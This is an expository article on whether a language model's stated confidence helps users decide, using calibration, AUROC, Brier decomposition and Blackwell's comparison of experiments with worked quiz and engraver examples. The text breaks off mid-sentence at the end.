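# Does a language model's stated confidence improve people's decisions?

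## Answers, stated confidence and the decisions that depend on them

A language model is a computer program that generates text. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude use language models to answer questions, and their wrong answers read about as fluently as their right ones. An assistant can also state, in a number or in words, how likely its answer is to be right. This is the model's stated confidence. It is meant to show users which answers are doubtful so that they know which ones to check. Whether it helps in this way depends on the model, the user and what the user plans to do with the answer.

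Suppose someone asks when a village school opened, and the model's best answer is 1874. It can give that answer in three forms:

- "The school opened in 1874."
- "The school opened in 1874 (70% confident)."
- "I think the school opened in 1874, but I'm not certain."

A language model can give an answer with no indication of confidence, with a percentage, or with a hedging phrase. Users can calculate with a percentage. A hedging phrase is closer to how people talk, but ordinary users have to guess what probability it stands for because they aren't given definitions. Researchers sometimes define the phrases in advance. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives models ten phrases to choose from, with "Likely" standing for 60–70% and "Almost certain" for 90–100%.

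Answers given with a particular number, a particular phrase or no indication of confidence each have a track record, which is how often they turn out right. For example, someone who has asked a model many local history questions may know that it gets about 60% of them right, and can act on that even when the model states no confidence.

### When an answer is good enough to act on

A decision problem consists of the actions open to a user and what each one pays if the answer is right or wrong. In the simplest case the user either acts on the answer or does not. Compared with not acting, acting on a right answer gains an amount g and acting on a wrong one loses an amount l. If the answer has probability p of being right, acting brings on average

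p × g − (1 − p) × l.

This is positive when p × g is larger than (1 − p) × l, which rearranges to p > l/(g + l). The fraction on the right is the user's decision threshold, t. Because t depends only on the ratio of loss to gain, doubling both doesn't change it.

The formula has long been used in medicine, where the action is a treatment and p is the probability that the patient has the disease. Rousson and Zumbrunn (2011), in *Decision curve analysis revisited*, derive it this way and add that the threshold varies between clinicians and between patients. *The threshold model revisited* describes the classic version by Pauker and Kassirer, which assigns a separate value to each of four outcomes (treated or untreated, ill or healthy). In that version, g is how much treatment helps someone who has the disease, and l is how much it harms someone who does not.

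Now take two people who receive the same answer about the school, at 70%.

One person is playing a quiz that awards a point for a right answer and deducts a quarter of a point for a wrong one. Answering gains her points on average if the chance of being right is above 0.25/1.25, or 20%. "1874" has a 70% chance of being right, so she answers, for an average gain of 0.7 − 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.625 points over staying silent, which scores zero.

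The other is an engraver about to cast a plaque for the school wall. He can pay an archivist £100 to confirm the date first. If he skips the check and the date is right, he saves £100. If the date is wrong, he must pay £500 for a new plaque, which leaves him £400 worse off after subtracting the fee he avoided. His threshold for skipping the check is therefore 400/500, or 80%. If the date has a 70% chance of being right, skipping the check would cost him £50 on average (£70 of expected savings against £120 of expected losses), so he should call the archivist.

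Both are right, even though they make opposite decisions from the same stated confidence. Real thresholds vary even more widely. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* describes a patient who should be treated if the risk of disease is 5% or more, which means considering an untreated disease 19 times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

A model that declines to answer when in doubt, instead of stating its confidence, has to apply one threshold to every user. A 50% threshold would give the engraver dates he shouldn't use, while an 80% threshold would withhold answers the quiz player would want. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose tests that announce the threshold. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, and the grader gives one point for a right answer, none for "I don't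 know" and a penalty of t/(1 − t) for a mistake. This is the formula above with g set to 1, and at t = 90% a mistake loses nine points. They also observe that if the test doesn't state the threshold, no single model will be best in general unless it is always right. People usually don't state a threshold when they talk to a chat assistant. If the model states its probability p, users can, at least in principle, apply their own t.

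### Calibration, and what it leaves out

The formula requires the true probability p, but the user has only the model's stated confidence. That number can stand in for p if the model is calibrated, meaning that answers it gives with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time, and likewise for every other level. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, write this condition as Pr(right | stated confidence = p) = p.

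Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, shows that if predictions are calibrated across cases with the same stakes, the expected payoffs add up to the total the user actually receives. An engraver who cast a hundred plaques on dates given at 70% would get 70 right and 30 wrong, saving £7,000 and losing £12,000. The net loss of £5,000 is a hundred times the £50 loss per plaque that the formula predicted. The predictions must be calibrated on the user's own cases, though, and a model that is calibrated over all the questions people ask it can still be overconfident about village schools.

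The usual measure of miscalibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort a model's answers into bins by stated confidence and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers. A score of zero means perfect calibration. The method varies between papers, so their figures are not always comparable. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) uses ten bins with equal numbers of answers and the absolute gap, while *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) describes a squared gap.

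A model's stated confidence can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless to a user. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the simplest example, a model that attaches 60% to every answer and is right 60% of the time. The 60% doesn't help a user tell right answers from wrong ones. The engraver always checks before casting and the quiz player always answers, as they would if the model stated no confidence and they knew it was right 60% of the time. Höltgen makes the general point that calibration gives the number of events that will occur but not which ones.

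Discrimination is how well a model's stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so it doesn't measure calibration, as Kadavath and colleagues point out. A model could halve every figure it gives and keep the same score.

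When a model's confidence only weakly separates right answers from wrong ones, withholding doubtful answers also loses many right ones, even if the model is well calibrated. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that got a quarter of its answers wrong. Withholding enough doubtful answers to reduce the error rate to 5% also meant withholding 52% of the right ones.

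Three imaginary models show how a model can have one of the two properties without the other. All three give the same answers, 60% of which are right. Their accuracy is 90% on half of the questions and 30% on the other half. They differ only in the confidence they state.

| Model | Stated confidence on the two halves | Expected calibration error (absolute gap) | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
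| Constant | 60% and 60% | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| Sorted | 90% and 30% | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| Overconfident | 95% and 85% | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.30 |

The Brier score in the last column is the average squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. A right answer given at 70% scores 0.09 and a wrong one 0.49, so lower is better. The score mixes calibration with discrimination, and a result that *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) credits to Murphy in 1973 takes the mixture apart:

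Brier score = uncertainty − resolution + reliability.

*An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition* (2026) writes uncertainty as Var(Y), resolution as Var(E[Y | F]) and reliability as E[(F − E[Y | F])²], where F is the forecast and Y is the outcome. Uncertainty depends only on how often the answers are right, so it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three models. Resolution measures how much the track records at different confidence levels vary around the overall rate. It is zero for the constant model. The other two models have track records of 90% and 30%, each 30 points away from 60%, so their resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Reliability is the average squared gap between the stated number and the track record, so a large value is bad, despite the name. It is zero for the constant and sorted models and about 0.15 for the overconfident one.

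*Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* counts a forecast as useful when its resolution exceeds its reliability term. The overconfident model fails that test, and its Brier score is worse than that of the model that attaches 60% to every answer. Yet its numbers sort the answers exactly as well as the sorted model's do. A user who had learned that its "95%" means 90% and its "85%" means 30% would lose nothing from the exaggeration, but an engraver who believed the stated numbers would cast every plaque unchecked. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the decomposition beyond squared error to every strictly proper score, meaning any score on which forecasters do best on average only by giving their true estimate.

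The Brier score doesn't take the user's threshold into account, so an improvement in it can be worth a lot to one user and nothing to another. Medical researchers use net benefit to measure what a prediction is worth at a given threshold, t. For a user of a language model, net benefit is the share of answers that the user acts on and that are right, minus t/(1 − t) times the share that the user acts on and that are wrong. For the engraver, the multiplier t/(1 − t) is 4. With the constant model he never acts, so his net benefit is zero. With the sorted model he acts only on the 90% answers, which gives 0.45 − 4 × 0.05 = 0.25. The unit is his gain from a right answer, so this comes to £25 per question. The quiz player, whose threshold is 20%, answers every question with either model, since even the 30% answers are above her threshold. Her net benefit is 0.5 with both models, so she gains nothing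 from the better-sorted confidence.

### How researchers came to ask models for their confidence

Researchers first studied how chatbots word their answers. Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020), in *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, found that only 14% of one chatbot's confident answers to trivia questions were right. They trained a second program to estimate the chance that an answer was correct and used the estimate to control the phrasing, producing answers such as "I'm not sure, but my guess is Los Angeles." In 2022 Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to follow its answers to arithmetic problems with a label such as "61%" or "Medium". They believed it was the first model to express calibrated uncertainty about its own answers in words. In the same year, Kadavath and colleagues used the probability that a model assigned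 internally to its answer being true. In 2023 Tian and colleagues asked chat models to state their confidence as a number. The stated figures were typically better calibrated than estimates from repeatedly sampling the same model's answers, often with about half the calibration error. But Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, found that the stated figures were well above the models' accuracy, falling mostly between 80% and 100% and usually in multiples of five. The survey *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) counted 53 relevant publications since 2022.

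### Two questions about the same number

Most of that early work tested models without users. Including users raises two questions that need different kinds of evidence.

Whether stated confidence helps the engraver depends on his threshold, how often the model has been right at each level of confidence on the sort of question he asks, and what he takes the number to mean. Given all three, the answer can be calculated as above, though it is hard to find out how people interpret the number without watching them.

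A company that offers one assistant to millions of people has to decide whether the assistant should state its confidence, without knowing which users are playing a quiz and which are casting a plaque. An average over users is not enough to decide this, because a large gain for some can hide a loss for others. The company would like a guarantee that answers with stated confidence are at least as good as the same answers without it, whatever the stakes. Statisticians make this kind of comparison with the Blackwell order, which ranks one signal above another only if it is at least as good for every decision problem.

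## Theory: a reader who knows what the confidence means

The guarantee the company wants holds only for users who know how often the model has been right at every level of confidence. For these users the stated number is only a label, so its calibration doesn't matter, and a green dot with the same track record would be just as useful.

### Garbling and Blackwell's theorem

In this theory, a signal is whatever a person observes before choosing. It is informative if some observations are more likely in one state of the world than in another. Here the state is either that the model's answer is right or that it is wrong.

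Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, set out two ways of comparing signals. In the first, which Blackwell took from Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, signal X is more informative than signal Y if, in every decision problem, a person with X can achieve whatever a person with Y can achieve. The second, which doesn't involve decisions, is whether someone who sees only X could produce Y from it by discarding part of X or adding random noise. If so, Y is a garbling of X.

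Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent decision making*, write the definition as

σ′(d′ | s) = Σ κ(d, d′) σ(d | s), summed over d,

where σ(d | s) is the probability of observing d in state s, and κ(d, d′) is the probability of replacing d with d′. The replacement depends only on the observation and not on the state, so whoever garbles a signal needs no knowledge of which answers are right and can't add any.

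Suppose a model answers 100 local history questions and gets 70 right. It labels 60 of the answers "high" confidence, and 54 of those are right. It labels the other 40 "low", and 16 of those are right. The track records are 90% for "high" and 40% for "low". Now suppose a faulty display swaps the label on a random fifth of the answers. On average, "high" appears on 56 answers, 83% of them right, and "low" on 44, 54% of them right. The labels are still informative, but less so. A display that shows no labels is also a garbling, because it discards the label.

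X is at least as good as Y in every decision problem if and only if Y is a garbling of X. Blackwell proved the "if" direction in 1951, but he proved the converse only for two states and left the general case open. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he credited Sherman and Stein with a proof for signals that have finitely many outcomes, then gave a new proof without that restriction.

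More surprisingly, the converse also holds. If nobody could produce Y from X, then Y is the better signal for at least one decision problem.

### Why adding confidence cannot hurt this reader

Deleting the confidence attached to a claim is a form of garbling. By the theorem, a reader who sees both the claim and its confidence can therefore do at least as well in every decision problem as one who sees only the claim.

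The result also has a direct proof. A user with bare claims follows some rule for turning claims into actions, such as "cast any date the model gives". If she gets the same claims with confidence attached, she can ignore the confidence and follow her old rule, taking the same action on every claim and getting the same payoff. Her best rule for using the confidence therefore can't do worse, and it may do better.

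In symbols, let c be the claim, s the stated confidence and u(a) the payoff of action a. Then

Σ_c max_a Σ_s Pr(c, s) E[u(a) | c, s] ≤ Σ_c Σ_s max_a Pr(c, s) E[u(a) | c, s].

On the left, the user picks one action for each claim, while on the right she picks one for each combination of claim and confidence. She can still pick the same action for a claim at every level of confidence, so the right side can't be smaller.

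The proof holds for any number of actions and any stakes. It also holds when an answer can be wrong in many ways, as with a date, where an error of one year may matter less than an error of fifty. Zhang and colleagues prove the more general result that any function of a signal is a garbling of that signal. They use it to show that a vote among several language models can't carry more information than the models have between them.

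The argument holds even if the stated confidence is uninformative. If a model chose between "high" and "low" by tossing a coin, a user who knew this would ignore the labels and decide as well as they would without them.

### Who gains, and how much

Whether a user gains anything depends on her threshold. To put users on a common scale, let acting pay 1 − t if the answer is right and −t if it is wrong, and let not acting pay zero. If an answer has probability p of being right, acting on it pays on average

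p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t.

With bare claims, each of the 100 answers has a 70% chance of being right. If the user's threshold t is below 0.7, she acts and gets 0.7 − t per answer on average. Otherwise she does not act and gets zero. With the labels, her average per answer over all 100 is the sum of two parts: 0.6 × (0.9 − t) from the "high" answers if t is below 0.9, and 0.4 × (0.4 − t) from the "low" ones if t is below 0.4.

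| Threshold t | Payoff per answer, bare claims | Payoff per answer, with confidence | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.04 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Users with thresholds up to 0.4 act on every answer with or without the labels, so the labels don't help them. Between 0.4 and 0.7, a user without labels would act on every answer, and with them she can skip the 40 that lose her money on average. Between 0.7 and 0.9, a user without labels wouldn't act on any answer, and with them she can act on 60. The gain is largest at 0.7, where a user without labels is indifferent between acting and not acting. From 0.9 upwards, even the "high" answers aren't reliable enough to be worth acting on.

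The quiz player, with a threshold of 20%, gains nothing from these labels. The engraver, with a threshold of 80%, gains 0.06 on the common scale, or £30 per answer, because his payoffs of £100 and −£400 are 500 times those in the formula. Over 100 plaques he would cast 60 dates unchecked, saving £5,400 on the 54 right ones and losing £2,400 on the six wrong ones. With the faulty display his gain would fall to £8 per answer.

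So the ranking holds for every user, but the confidence helps only those who act differently because of it. If nearly all of the company's users were quiz players, these labels would help very few people, though they wouldn't harm anyone.

### When two ways of stating confidence have no ranking

The theorem is less helpful to a company that has already decided to state confidence and is choosing how. Take the same 100 answers, 70 of them right, and two schemes for labelling them:

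- Scheme A marks 30 answers as certain, and all 30 are right. The other 70 have a track record of 57%.
- Scheme B marks 20 answers as surely wrong, and all 20 are wrong. The other 80 have a track record of 87.5%.

| Threshold t | Bare claims | Scheme A | Scheme B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| 0.7 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| 0.95 | 0 | 0.015 | 0 |

Both schemes are necessarily at least as good as bare claims for every user. Users with thresholds below 80% do better with B than with A, and those with thresholds above 80% do at least as well with A as with B. The engraver, whose threshold is exactly 80%, gets £30 per answer from either scheme. The quiz player gains nothing from A, but with B she avoids 20 wrong answers in every hundred, which is worth 0.05 points per question.

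With A, a user can act on 30 right answers without acting on any wrong ones, which is impossible with B. To act on all 70 right answers, she must also act on all 30 wrong ones with A, but on only ten with B. Blackwell showed in 1953 that when there are only two states, here right and wrong, it is enough to compare the schemes on two kinds of error, acting on wrong answers and failing to act on right ones.

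In 1951, Blackwell gave a quick check for schemes with two labels. One scheme ranks above another exactly when its upper track record is at least as high and its lower one at least as low. A's upper track record is higher (100% against 87.5%), but B's lower one is lower (0% against 57%), so neither scheme ranks above the other. Blackwell applied the check to a survey that tests whether two traits are linked in a population. The statistician can sample from one of four groups, the people with or without each trait. Sampling from the rarest group is best whatever the stakes, but two of the other options generally can't be ranked against each other.

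The usual scores don't show the disagreement. If each scheme states its true track records as percentages, A has a Brier score of 0.171 and an AUROC of 0.71, while B has 0.088 and 0.83. Both scores favour B, although B is useless to a user with a threshold of 95%. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (Delong and Wüthrich, 2026) discusses a further objection, due to Hand, to using AUROC this way. Comparing forecasters by AUROC amounts to averaging their losses over a range of stakes, but the weight on each set of stakes depends on the forecaster, so A's losses are weighted differently from B's.

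If the company can run both schemes on the same answers, it can show users both labels. The 30 answers that A marks as certain can't overlap with the 20 that B marks as surely wrong. That leaves 50 answers, of which 40 are right. Users then see 30 answers at 100%, 50 at 80% and 20 at 0%. Users with a threshold below 80% get the same payoff as with B, and those with a threshold above 80% get the same payoff as with A, so every user gets the better of the two.

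Users would need the track record of each combination of labels, which they can't always work out from the labels' separate track records. *Refinement as a Service* (Tang and Zhang, 2026) illustrates this with two platforms that predict clicks on an advertisement. In the easy case, visitors fall into three equally common types. One platform predicts a 30% chance of a click for types A and B together, and the other predicts 10% for type A alone, so type B must click 50% of the time. In the hard case, visitors fall into four types, which one platform groups as AB and CD and the other as AC and BD. The four group averages aren't enough to work out the rate for any single type, so someone would have to record the outcomes for each combination.

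### Curves, spreads and refinement

Checking every decision problem one by one is impossible, but with only two states a single graph is enough. For a given scheme, let F(x) be the share of answers whose track record is x or lower, and let S(t) be the area under F between 0 and t. This is the integrated distribution function. The user's payoff per answer is then

0.7 − t + S(t).

The first part, 0.7 − t, is what she would get by acting on every answer. S(t) is what she gains by not acting on answers below her threshold. In the 100-answer example at t = 0.5, the 40 "low" answers are each 0.1 below the threshold, so S(0.5) is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, the gain in the first table.

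All schemes for labelling the same answers share the first part, so the scheme with the larger S(t) is better at threshold t. If one scheme's curve is never below another's, that scheme is at least as good for every reader. The curve for bare claims stays at zero until 70% and then climbs. A's curve starts to climb at 57%. B's climbs slowly from the start, and A's overtakes it at 80%. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) double the largest difference between two such curves to get the informativeness gap between calibrated forecasters.

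The graph covers only the choice between acting and not acting, but the result extends to problems with more options. Suppose the engraver could also leave the date off the plaque. The average payoff from each action is a straight line in p, and his best payoff at each p is the highest of these lines. The best payoff is therefore a curve made of straight pieces, which bends upwards wherever he switches from one action to another. Blackwell showed that one can build any such curve by adding together the curves for threshold problems, one for each bend. A scheme that is at least as good at every threshold is therefore at least as good for the whole problem.

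Another way to see the ranking is to sort answers into piles. Bare claims form one pile of 100 with a track record of 70%. The labels split it into 60 answers at 90% and 40 at 40%, which still average 70%. Statisticians call such a split a mean-preserving spread. Blackwell proved that X ranks above Y exactly when the track records under X are a mean-preserving spread of those under Y. He wrote this condition as E(p₁ | p₂) = p₂, where p₁ is the track record under X and p₂ is the track record under Y. Splitting the "high" pile again, into 30 answers at 100% and 30 at 80%, would raise the payoff of a user with a threshold of 85% from 0.03 to 0.045, and no user's payoff would fall.

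The piles also show why A and B can't be ranked. B has a pile of 20 answers that are all wrong, and however it is split, every part stays at 0%. A has no pile at 0%, so B can't be split into A. A can't be split into B either, because A's pile at 100% can only be split into more piles at 100%, which B doesn't have. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) applies the mean-preserving-spread test to people's own judgements after they have worked with an AI system.

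DeGroot and Fienberg applied the same idea to weather forecasting in the early 1980s and called it refinement. *Refinement revisited with connections to Bayes error, conditional entropy and calibrated classifiers* (Masnadi-Shirazi, 2013) retells their example of two forecasters in a place where it rains on half of all days. One always gives a 50% chance of rain, while the other gives 100% on the rainy days and 0% on the dry ones. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the first is the least refined possible and the second the most. In general, calibrated forecaster A is at least as refined as calibrated forecaster B if someone could simulate B's forecasts from A's, which is the same as Blackwell's ranking.

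Foster and Hart point out in *Calibeating* that forecasters can always make their calibration score arbitrarily small, so a good score is no evidence of expertise. They prefer the Brier score, and call the part of it that measures sorting the refinement score. But the refinement score is a single number, and B would do better than A on it, as it does on the whole Brier score.

Relabelling a model's confidence cannot make it more refined, because labels computed from the original ones contain no extra information. A company that converts "95%" to "90%" to improve calibration therefore adds nothing for a reader who already knew the track record. Masnadi-Shirazi also argues that two calibrated forecasters with the same evidence must make the same forecasts, so only new evidence can improve refinement. His argument requires forecasters to give a different forecast for each different piece of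 evidence. A model that attaches 60% to every answer doesn't meet that requirement, and it could become more refined by using the evidence it already has.

One forecaster ranks above another only if their curves don't cross. Delong and Wüthrich, who use the Lorenz curve to plot the same distribution in a different way, observe that such pairs are "very rare in practice". A company that compares two models, or two prompts for eliciting confidence, should therefore expect each to suit some users better. But an answer with its confidence can always be ranked against the same answer without it.

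### Better informed but less sure

*Measuring Choice Difficulty* (Chambers, Masatlioglu and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example in which a person decides better but is less sure of having chosen the right option. Asking users how sure they are of their decisions is therefore not a reliable way to check whether the model's stated confidence helps them.

Suppose one option pays 1 for certain, and another pays 100 with a probability of 2% and otherwise nothing. A person who can't tell them apart and picks at random gets an average payoff of 1.5 and has a 50% chance of picking the option that turns out better. If a signal reveals which is which, she should choose the risky option, because its average payoff is 2. The signal raises her expected payoff but lowers her chance of picking the option that turns out better from 50% to 2%.

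This happens because the payoffs are lopsided. Chambers and colleagues also prove that in tasks that pay only for being correct, a person's confidence in her choices and her expected payoff rise and fall together. Researchers who pay participants a fixed amount per correct choice could therefore use their confidence to judge how well they decide, if they report it accurately. Confidence could be misleading for people like the engraver, who loses four times as much from a wrong date as he gains from a right one.

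### Where the guarantee stops

The proof compares a claim with the same claim plus confidence. If asking a model for its confidence changes its answers, the proof no longer applies. Suppose that in the 100-answer example only 12 of the "low" answers were right instead of 16, because having to state its confidence made the model less accurate. The engraver would still gain £30 per answer, since he uses only the "high" ones. The quiz player acts on every answer, so she would be worse off than with the original bare claims.

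A developer can avoid this by asking for the confidence after the answer is fixed. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, models first answered a multiple-choice question, then received the question again with their own answer and rated how likely it was to be correct. However, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that equivalent prompts can change the scores for a fixed answer enough to alter decisions based on a threshold. A track record therefore applies only to the wording used to collect it, and a user may be relying on the wrong figures if the wording has changed since they learned it.

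The guarantee also fails if the model replaces its claim with a weaker one. A model with low confidence in "1874" might answer "in the 1870s" instead. The weaker answer is more likely to be right, but the engraver can't use it on a plaque that needs a year, however high the model's stated confidence.

If the assistant refused to give the 40 "low" answers, the engraver would do as well as with the labels, but the quiz player would score 0.1 points less per question than with bare claims. An assistant that refuses when in doubt therefore can't be ranked against one that always gives a bare claim. Both rank below an assistant that gives every answer with its confidence, because a user could reproduce either one by ignoring the confidence labels or the "low" answers.

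Reading a label takes time and attention, which the theorem leaves out. If reading each label subtracted 0.02 on the common scale, the labels in the 100-answer example would benefit only users with thresholds between 45% and about 87%. Everyone else would be slightly worse off if they had to read them. Users who can skip the label avoid most of this loss, so showing the confidence on request comes closer to meeting the theorem's condition than putting it in every sentence.

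The most demanding condition is that the user knows the track record. Rosenthal shows that one part of this knowledge, how common each state is, matters less than it seems. People in his model don't know this, but they see the overall distribution of signals and judge each action by its worst case among the possibilities that remain. A signal that ranks above another in Blackwell's order is still at least as good for them. But they do know how often each signal occurs in each state. For a user of a language model, this would mean knowing how often right answers and wrong answers each receive the label "high", which she is unlikely to know. Rosenthal points to work by Wang on signals whose meaning is uncertain, and by Whitmeyer on people who don't update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

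Some mistakes about the track record are harmless. If the engraver thought "high" answers were right only 75% of the time, he would check every date. He would miss the £30 gain but be no worse off than with bare claims. If he thought "low" answers were right 85% of the time, he would cast every plaque unchecked and lose an average of £50 per answer, whereas with bare claims he would lose nothing. A user who takes an overconfident model's numbers at face value makes the second kind of mistake.

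## Theory: a reader who takes the confidence at face value

A user who has never checked a model's answers doesn't know its track record. If the model states 95% confidence, her simplest option is to act as if the answer had a 95% chance of being right. Stated confidence can make this face-value reader's decisions worse, depending on the numbers the model states and on how much she would have trusted the same answers without them.

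### A model that always states 95%

Suppose a model states 95% confidence in every answer, and 70% of its answers are right. A reader who takes that confidence at face value acts on every answer if her threshold t is below 95% and on none if it is higher. On the common scale, acting on a right answer scores 1 − t and acting on a wrong one scores −t, so each answer she acts on scores 0.7 − t on average, whatever she believes.

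Without the stated confidence, the reader would see only the answers. If she knows that 70% of them are right, she acts when her threshold is below 70%. If she takes them as certain, she always acts.

| Threshold t | "95%" at face value | Bare claims, track record known | Bare claims taken as certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.8 | −0.10 | 0 | −0.10 |
| 0.9 | −0.20 | 0 | −0.20 |
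| 0.98 | 0 | 0 | −0.28 |

The stated 95% never leads to better decisions than bare claims with a known track record. Users with thresholds below 70% act either way, and users with thresholds above 95% don't act either way. Users with a threshold t between 70% and 95% act because they trust the number, when they shouldn't. They lose t − 0.7 per answer, which approaches 0.25 as t nears 95%. The engraver, whose threshold is 80%, would cast every plaque unchecked and lose £50 per answer on average. With the track record and no number, he would have called the archivist and lost nothing.

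A reader who takes the stated 95% at face value never does worse than one who takes bare claims as certain. The engraver would lose £50 per answer either way. But suppose he gets an order for a stone monument, where skipping the check saves £100 if the date is right and leaves him £4,900 worse off if it is wrong. His threshold is now 98%. If he took bare claims as certain, he would carve every date without checking and lose £1,400 per answer on average. The stated 95% is 25 points too high, but it is below 98%, so he checks.

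A wary user might guess that only half of the bare claims are right. If her threshold is between 50% and 70%, the stated 95% helps her, because it leads her to act on answers worth acting on. If her threshold is between 70% and 95%, it harms her. Among people who think bare claims are less than 70% reliable, the 95% helps some and harms others. It never helps people who think they are 70–95% reliable, and it never harms people who think they are more reliable than that.

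So a company could know its model's track record exactly and still not know whether stating the 95% is better than stating no confidence. It would also need to know how its users read claims without a stated confidence, which it can learn only from experiments with readers.

### What believing the numbers can cost

Computer scientists have proposed several ways to measure how much a reader can lose by taking stated confidence at face value. Each measures the loss in the decision problem where it is largest, so a small value guarantees that every such reader loses little.

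*U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) considers a forecaster who doesn't know what the user has at stake. The user trusts each forecast and takes the action that would be best if it were true. The paper compares her total payoff with what she would have earned if every forecast had been the overall rate at which the event happens. The U-calibration error is the largest shortfall across all decision problems with payoffs between −1 and 1. When a language model states no confidence, a user who knows how often its claims are right can rely on that overall rate. The U-calibration error therefore measures how much worse off she could be if she trusted the model's stated confidence instead.

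A forecaster can have a good Brier score and still have a large U-calibration error. Kleinberg and colleagues give an example in which an event, say rain, happens half of the time, and a forecaster who gives only 0% or 100% is wrong 20% of the time. This forecaster's Brier score is 0.2, which is better than the 0.25 of one who always gives 50%. Each day, a user chooses between two bets. A bet on rain gains 0.9 if it rains and loses 0.1 if it doesn't, while a bet on a dry day gains 0.1 if it stays dry and loses 0.9 if it rains. If the forecast is always 50%, she always bets on rain and averages 0.4. If she trusts the first forecaster instead, she bets on a dry day whenever the forecast is 0%, but it rains on one in five of those days and she loses 0.9, so her overall average falls to 0.3.

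Switching to a different score doesn't solve the problem. For any bounded proper score, there is provably a forecaster who scores as well as the overall rate but still causes some user a substantial loss.

Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, use a more demanding comparison. They replace each stated number with how often it is actually right, so a "95%" that is right 70% of the time becomes "70%", and ask how much a face-value reader would gain from the change. The calibration decision loss is the largest such gain across all decision problems with payoffs between 0 and 1. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) describes the same idea in terms of regret. A user's regret is how much more she would have gained by taking the best action in hindsight for each number she was shown, instead of trusting the numbers. Forecasts are perfectly calibrated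 if and only if no user has any regret in any decision problem.

Hu and Wu show that the two measures can differ, using a forecaster that gives a 25% chance of rain on every dry day and 75% on every wet day. No user would do better with a constant 50%, so the U-calibration error is zero. But a user with a threshold of 20% acts even on the dry days and loses 0.2 on each. She would have avoided that loss if the forecaster had given 0% on those days, so the calibration decision loss is positive.

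The calibration decision loss is at most twice the expected calibration error and at least its square. A low calibration error therefore limits the loss for every face-value reader, but a high one needn't mean that anybody loses much. Hu and Wu describe a forecaster that gives a 40% chance of rain when the true rate is 20%, and 60% when it is 80%, so its calibration error is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella whenever rain is more likely than not loses nothing, because each forecast is on the same side of 50% as the true rate.

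The loss also tends to be small when a forecaster uses many different numbers. Suppose a forecaster spreads its forecasts evenly over 100 levels, from 1% to 100%, and is off by 10 points at every level, for a calibration error of 0.1. A user with a threshold of 50% can choose wrongly only when the forecast is within 10 points of 50%, which is true of about a fifth of the forecasts. If she scores 1 when her action matches the outcome and 0 when it doesn't, each wrong choice lowers her expected score by at most twice the 10-point error. Her average loss is therefore at most about 2 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.04.

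This offers less protection with language models, because they mostly state a few round numbers, as Xiong and colleagues found. A model that uses few confidence levels can mislead the same user on a large share of its answers. The model that always states 95% is the extreme case, because any user it misleads is misled on every answer.

A single user doesn't need a model to be calibrated at every confidence level. Höltgen calls stated probabilities calibrated on a set of cases if they add up to the number of events that happen. Suppose a model's "95%" answers are right 85% of the time and its equally common "85%" answers are right 95% of the time. The engraver acts on both, and 90% of them are right overall, which matches the average stated confidence. A user with a threshold of 90% acts only on the "95%" answers, losing an average of 0.05 on each, and skips the "85%" answers, from which he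 would have gained. A company with users at every threshold needs the stated confidence to match the share of right answers at every level.

### The informativeness gap

U-calibration and the calibration decision loss both compare a forecaster with a corrected version of itself. But a company usually wants to compare two options it could offer, such as two models, or the same answer with and without a stated confidence, and possibly neither is calibrated.

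Feng and colleagues define the informativeness gap of forecaster A over forecaster B as the largest gain in average payoff that a face-value reader could get from using A instead of B in any decision problem of a fixed scale. These problems can have any number of actions, but each action's payoff may differ by at most 1 between the two outcomes. The gap equals B's U-calibration error on this scale if A always states the overall rate, and B's calibration decision loss if A states B's true track records.

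They also extend their formula for calibrated forecasters to miscalibrated ones, by adding a correction to each integrated distribution function, S(t). Let f(p) be the share of answers with stated confidence p, and let κ(p) be the track record of those answers. The adjusted curve is

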